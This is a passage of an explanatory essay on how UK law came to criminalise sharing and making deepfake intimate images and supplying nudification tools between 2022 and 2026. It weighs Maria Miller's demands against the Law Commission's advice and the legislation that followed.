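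A broad offence is harder to draft than a narrow one. Parliament can describe upskirting in a few lines, but a law on all intimate images has to define "intimate" without criminalising parents who share a picture of a toddler in the bath. This difficulty was the strongest reason both for Miller to want the Law Commission's help and for Cartlidge to let it finish its review.

### Two reviews and one bill

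Miller wanted the government to fast-track the Commission's recommendations through the Online Safety Bill. Cartlidge answered that the Commission expected to publish its final recommendations by spring 2022. He said the government should take time in such a complex area before deciding whether to add to the "raft of existing legislation". Miller replied that the consultation had finished "a month or two ago" and that the Commission had "already finished its deliberations". She still could not see why its recommendations could not come forward with the bill.

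Cartlidge thought Miller had mixed up two reviews. The Law Commission had reported on communications offences, and the culture department was considering that report. The review of taking, making and sharing intimate images was still in progress.

Cartlidge was right about the stage each review had reached, but probably wrong about Miller's mistake. She described recommendations that had gone out to consultation and were awaiting a final version. That fits the intimate image review, not the other one, whose final report was already out. Her error was to treat provisional proposals as nearly settled. According to the Law Commission, the consultation had closed on 27 May, more than six months earlier, and it had over 350 responses to consider. The Commission had not reached a final view. Its report appeared on 7 July 2022, slightly later than Cartlidge's timetable.

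There was a good case for waiting. People who had responded to the Commission could reasonably expect it to read their answers before ministers legislated, and the definition of an intimate image, the defences and the treatment of young offenders all needed care. Section 33 showed the risk of haste, since Parliament had passed it within a year of Miller's first speech on the subject and she was now asking MPs to repair it. If ministers waited, the Commission might also add an offence of making such images, which was missing from its February proposals, though in the end it did not.

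The argument against waiting was that Parliament does not often have a suitable bill before it. If the Online Safety Bill passed without a new offence, platforms would start work under the old definitions, and victims would depend on ministers finding time for another bill. The Commission had already identified the gaps in the law on altered images and on people who share pictures as a joke, so the government could have promised to close them and left the details until spring.

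Cartlidge could easily have promised to add an offence to the bill once the Commission reported, without asking it to hurry. The bill was still in draft, a joint committee of MPs and peers was due to report on it by 10 December, and ministers can amend a bill as it goes through Parliament. Miller's request for speed and his request for patience were therefore easier to reconcile than either suggested. The bill did not become law until 2023.

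Cartlidge offered Miller a meeting with the Law Commission. When she nodded, he said his officials had noted it and that he would be happy to arrange one. He assured her that the government would take her concerns into account when it considered the Commission's findings and whether the criminal law needed reform. The House adjourned at 5.10 pm, 28 minutes after she had begun her speech.

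## What became of each demand, 2022 to 2026

By the summer of 2026, Parliament had met most of Miller's demands, though not always in the form she wanted. Sharing a deepfake without consent became a crime in January 2024, making one in February 2026, and supplying a nudification tool in June 2026. Miller worked directly on the first change but lost her seat in the July 2024 general election, before the other two passed.

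### Sharing

The Law Commission published its final report on 7 July 2022 and recommended almost everything Miller had asked for on sharing. It had received 354 written responses. According to its summary of the report, more than 300 consultees supported making it a crime to take or share an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive.

The Commission kept the structure it had proposed in 2021, with a basic offence based on lack of consent and more serious offences for threats and particular motives. The basic offence would carry a maximum sentence of six months, and the others two or three years. An intimate image meant one that was sexual, nude or partly nude, or that showed someone using the toilet. The definition excluded pictures of young children that families ordinarily share, such as a toddler in the bath. A deepfake or nudified photograph counted if it appeared to be an intimate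 image of the victim.

Miller turned her proposals on sharing intimate images into amendments to the Online Safety Bill. On her website, she listed a basic offence, three offences that were more serious and carried maximum sentences of three years, anonymity for victims, and special measures in court such as screens. A further amendment would have given the money from Ofcom's fines to organisations that support victims. None of the amendments created an offence of making such images, although she had asked for one in December 2021. *AI Regulation*, her response to a government consultation in 2023, said that offences of making and taking were "not possible within the scope" of the bill.

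The government accepted the Commission's recommendations on 25 November 2022, according to the Law Commission's project page. The Commission reported that day that the government would use the Online Safety Bill for the sharing offences and leave the taking offences to later legislation. Ministers had waited for the report and then used the bill Miller had named, a compromise that was already available when she and Cartlidge debated the subject.

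The ministry announced the details on 27 June 2023 in *Government crackdown on image-based abuse* (UK Government, 2023). It credited the Law Commission and the campaigning of Miller and Georgia Harrison, a television personality whose former partner had gone to prison that March for sharing a real recording of her.

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and the new offence came into force on 31 January 2024 as section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It replaced the section 33 offence. The prosecution must prove three things:

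1. The accused intentionally shared a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state.
2. That person did not consent.
3. The accused did not reasonably believe that they consented.

The words "appears to show" cover deepfakes and nudified images. A stranger who nudifies a woman's holiday photograph and posts it now commits a crime, even if he meant it as a joke. He faces up to six months in prison, or up to two years if the prosecution proves that he meant to alarm, distress or humiliate her or acted for sexual gratification. The victim also gets lifelong anonymity automatically, because the offence is in the Sexual Offences Act, which Miller had wanted to use in 2014.

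### The Commission's case against a making offence

The Commission advised against making it a crime to produce an intimate image that nobody shares. It accepted that the practice might be common and could cause harms similar to those of other intimate image abuse. But on the evidence it had heard, most of the harm arose when someone shared the image or threatened to, and the offences it recommended covered both.

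According to Allen, who cites the full report, the Commission conceded that making a deepfake violates the victim's sexual autonomy, but thought that a woman who did not know about the image suffered little or no harm. It considered secretly photographing her naked a more tangible invasion of privacy, whether or not she found out. Given the limited harm of making a deepfake, the Commission concluded that a making offence would interfere disproportionately with the maker's freedom of expression.

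Allen objected that this was inconsistent. The same report recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove actual harm in intimate image cases, because this would be difficult and obstruct convictions. Allen argued that if the wrong lies in the act rather than the resulting harm, making an image should be a crime too. But the two recommendations can be reconciled. Parliament can ban drink-driving because it tends to kill people, without requiring proof that a particular driver hurt anyone. Similarly, the Commission could decide that sharing usually does serious harm and private making usually does not.

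The comparison with secret photography is a better argument for a making offence. McGlynn and Toparlak (2025) developed it at length in *The 'new voyeurism'*, arguing that the law should treat making a deepfake as a modern form of voyeurism. The maker of a deepfake, unlike a voyeur, sees nothing real, but the Commission had already accepted that making the image violated the victim's autonomy. Its position therefore depended on the violation being too slight to punish on its own.

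The testimony Miller used in 2021 supports the Commission's view of where most harm arises, since both Mort and "Alana" described images that other people had seen. So does the case of "Jodie", a survivor who campaigned for a making offence. Someone posted her pictures on a deepfake forum, where users made a video and shared it. But harm can also begin before an image is shared. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself on a colleague's phone has to live with the possibility that he will send it to somebody. Clare McGlynn made this point when she described the image itself as an implicit threat in a November 2024 briefing.

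In the same briefing, McGlynn answered the argument from free expression. She wrote that a deepfake differs from a sexual fantasy, or even a drawing, because it is a digital file that the maker can share by accident or a hacker can steal. She added that fear of deepfakes restricts women's speech too, by driving them offline, and cited a *Glamour* survey in which 91% of respondents thought deepfakes threatened women's safety. *Glamour* was campaigning for a new law and had surveyed its own readers, so the figure is a poor guide to women's views in general. The point about leaks is more convincing, though it would also justify banning possession, which the Commission rejected partly because people forget what they have stored. An offence of making deepfakes avoids that problem because making one is a deliberate act.

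Miller continued to call for a making offence, and in her 2023 consultation response she gave a practical reason. After a large blackmail case, internet providers had failed to act on 15,000 of 150,000 reported pieces of content because they considered that content lawful. If making, taking and sharing intimate images without consent were all crimes, she argued, providers might block them as they block images of child abuse. This is a good argument for treating such images as illegal content, but a weaker one for a making offence, because once an image is online somebody has shared it and a sharing offence can apply.

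### How the government changed its mind

The government still agreed with the Commission in early 2024. Its factsheet on intimate images, *Criminal Justice Bill*, updated on 23 February, said that making an image without sharing it was "not sufficiently harmful or culpable" to be a crime. On 16 April, the government announced that it would add an offence of making such images to the bill. Laura Farris, the minister for victims, called the creation of deepfakes "completely unacceptable irrespective of whether the image is shared".

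The UK Government's announcement, *Government cracks down on 'deepfakes' creation* (2024), gave no new evidence about images that stay private. It quoted an editor at *Glamour* and Cally Jane Beech, a campaigner and former *Love Island* contestant, but did not mention Miller.

The proposed offence was also narrower than the one she had asked for. It carried an unlimited fine but no prison sentence, and McGlynn criticised it because prosecutors would have to prove an intention to cause distress or a motive of sexual gratification. Someone who plans to keep the image private is unlikely to intend to distress the victim, so most cases would have depended on proving gratification. The offence might not have covered people who make deepfakes to order for money.

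Even so, the largest deepfake pornography website and a nudification app blocked visitors from the UK after the announcement, according to McGlynn's briefing. The businesses evidently took the prospect of a law seriously, although users can get around such blocks by disguising their location.

The bill fell when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, then introduced a bill in the House of Lords. McGlynn had helped to develop it. It covered taking or making intimate images without consent, or asking someone else to make them, whatever the motive. McGlynn (2025), in *Parliament Debates Proposed Deepfake Law*, describes "resounding cross-party support" in the debate of 13 December 2024, but the new Labour government declined to back the bill.

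In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would create its own offences of making and requesting deepfakes (Solicitors Journal, *Deepfakes and the criminal law*). Its making offence was at first narrower than Owen's. By February, after further debate, ministers had agreed to adopt the consent-based version drafted by Owen and McGlynn (Durham University, *Changing the law on explicit deepfakes*, 2025). They put it into a bill mainly about the use of data, which became law on 19 June 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*).

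### The making offence

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film of that person in an intimate state. Retouching a genuine nude is not an offence if the result shows nothing more intimate than the original. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The accused has a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse, and the government must review that defence within two years of the offence coming into force.

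It is now a crime to make a fake nude image of someone without their consent, even if the maker never shares it. The law goes further than the Law Commission advised and matches what Miller asked for in December 2021.

A companion offence now makes it a crime to request such an image, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the recipient is. It would cover a post like the one inviting strangers to make fakes of Helen Mort. The sharing offence would cover the fakes themselves but not the post, because the photographs in it were innocent.

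Time limits may cause difficulty because an image made in secret may not come to light within three years. The limits are the same as for section 127 of the Communications Act.

The Act left ministers to choose when the offence would start, and they had not done so by the end of 2025. Then people on X, formerly Twitter, began using its AI tool Grok to turn photographs of women into sexualised images. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, made a statement to the Commons on 12 January 2026. Three days later the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which brought the offence into force on 6 February.

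Baroness Levitt, another justice minister, attributed the wait to the need to prepare the criminal justice system, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the law firm Wiggin thought the Grok controversy had prompted the government to act. The timing supports Wiggin, as does Davies-Jones's letter to the Commons Justice Committee, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026), which refers to "intense public concern in recent weeks".

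### The ban on nudification tools

The government announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, more than four years after Miller suggested one, and Parliament included it in the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the ban came into force on 29 June.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a program or service for generating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the accused was doing this. The maximum sentence is three years, far more than for using such a tool. Company directors who consent to the offence are also liable.

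The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images of anyone without consent. That comes close to Miller's 2021 call for software companies to design out such uses, at least for software that the offence covers. DeepSukebe, which advertised itself as a nudifier, could not have used the defence. A general image editor is a harder case, because a court would first have to decide whether the company was supplying it as a generator of intimate images.

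The ban does not solve the problem of anonymous operators abroad. The Act extends the offence to British nationals, residents and companies acting outside the UK, but the police still have to find them. The ban may have more effect on the companies that host these services. A host that did not know it was storing such a tool is protected only if it removes the tool promptly once it finds out. A site like DeepSukebe would now have more trouble finding a host in Britain.

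Ministers also proposed an amendment requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Miller had called for a reliable takedown system in her 2023 consultation response.

### Taking images and the sex offenders' register

Miller's demand that taking an intimate image without consent be an offence whatever the motive dates from 2018 and has taken the longest to meet. The 2026 Act creates this offence, alongside more serious ones that depend on motive. The law firm Kingsley Napley says the Act also covers copying, such as taking a screenshot of a picture that the sender meant to be temporary. But the relevant schedule, *Offences relating to semen-defaced images, intimate photographs or films and voyeurism*, was still not in force in July 2026.

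Miller also wanted all these crimes to be sex offences. They are now in the Sexual Offences Act, but conviction does not automatically put someone on the sex offenders' register. For sharing, only the sexual gratification offence can lead to registration. The Law Commission had recommended a further threshold, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Sexting* (2022). An adult offender would have to register only if the victim was under 18 or the court imposed a prison sentence, detention in hospital or a community sentence of at least 12 months. Someone who supplies a nudification tool must register only if sentenced to at least 12 months in prison.

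Section 138 adds no sex offender registration requirement for making an image. A man who makes deepfakes of several colleagues for his own gratification can therefore go to prison without going on the register, while one who shares a single image for the same purpose might have to register. The Commission favoured restraint because registration is one of the most intrusive orders available and should apply only to serious sexual cases. That is a fair reason not to register everyone who makes an image, but it doesn't explain why the most serious cases should be exempt.

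### Who achieved what

Of the changes she called for, Miller has the strongest claim to credit for the sharing offence. The government named her when it announced the change, and she says on her website that she "successfully secured" the amendments in November 2022. But the Law Commission had proposed criminalising the sharing of deepfakes in February 2021, months before she spoke to the BBC. She contributed in 2021 and 2022 by pressing for the reform and finding a bill that could include it.

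Miller and the committee she chaired in 2018 both asked for an offence of making these images years before ministers accepted one. Owen, McGlynn and campaigners such as Jodie were mainly responsible for getting it through Parliament. Durham University gives McGlynn part of the credit. It has an interest in promoting its own professor, but the government did adopt the text that she and Owen had drafted. Miller also raised the idea of banning the tools early, but the ban was the work of a later government and came almost two years after she left the Commons.

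| Miller's demand | Outcome | Date in force |
|---|---|---|
| Criminalise sharing deepfakes and nudified images without consent | Met, with no motive requirement for the basic offence | 31 January 2024 |
| Criminalise making them | Met, against the Law Commission's advice | 6 February 2026 |
| Ban nudification tools | Met, with a defence for suppliers who take all reasonable steps to prevent abuse | 29 June 2026 |
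| Criminalise taking intimate images without consent, whatever the motive | Passed in April 2026 | Not in force in July 2026 |
| Treat these crimes as sex offences | Partly met: they are in the Sexual Offences Act, but registration is limited | In stages from January 2024 |
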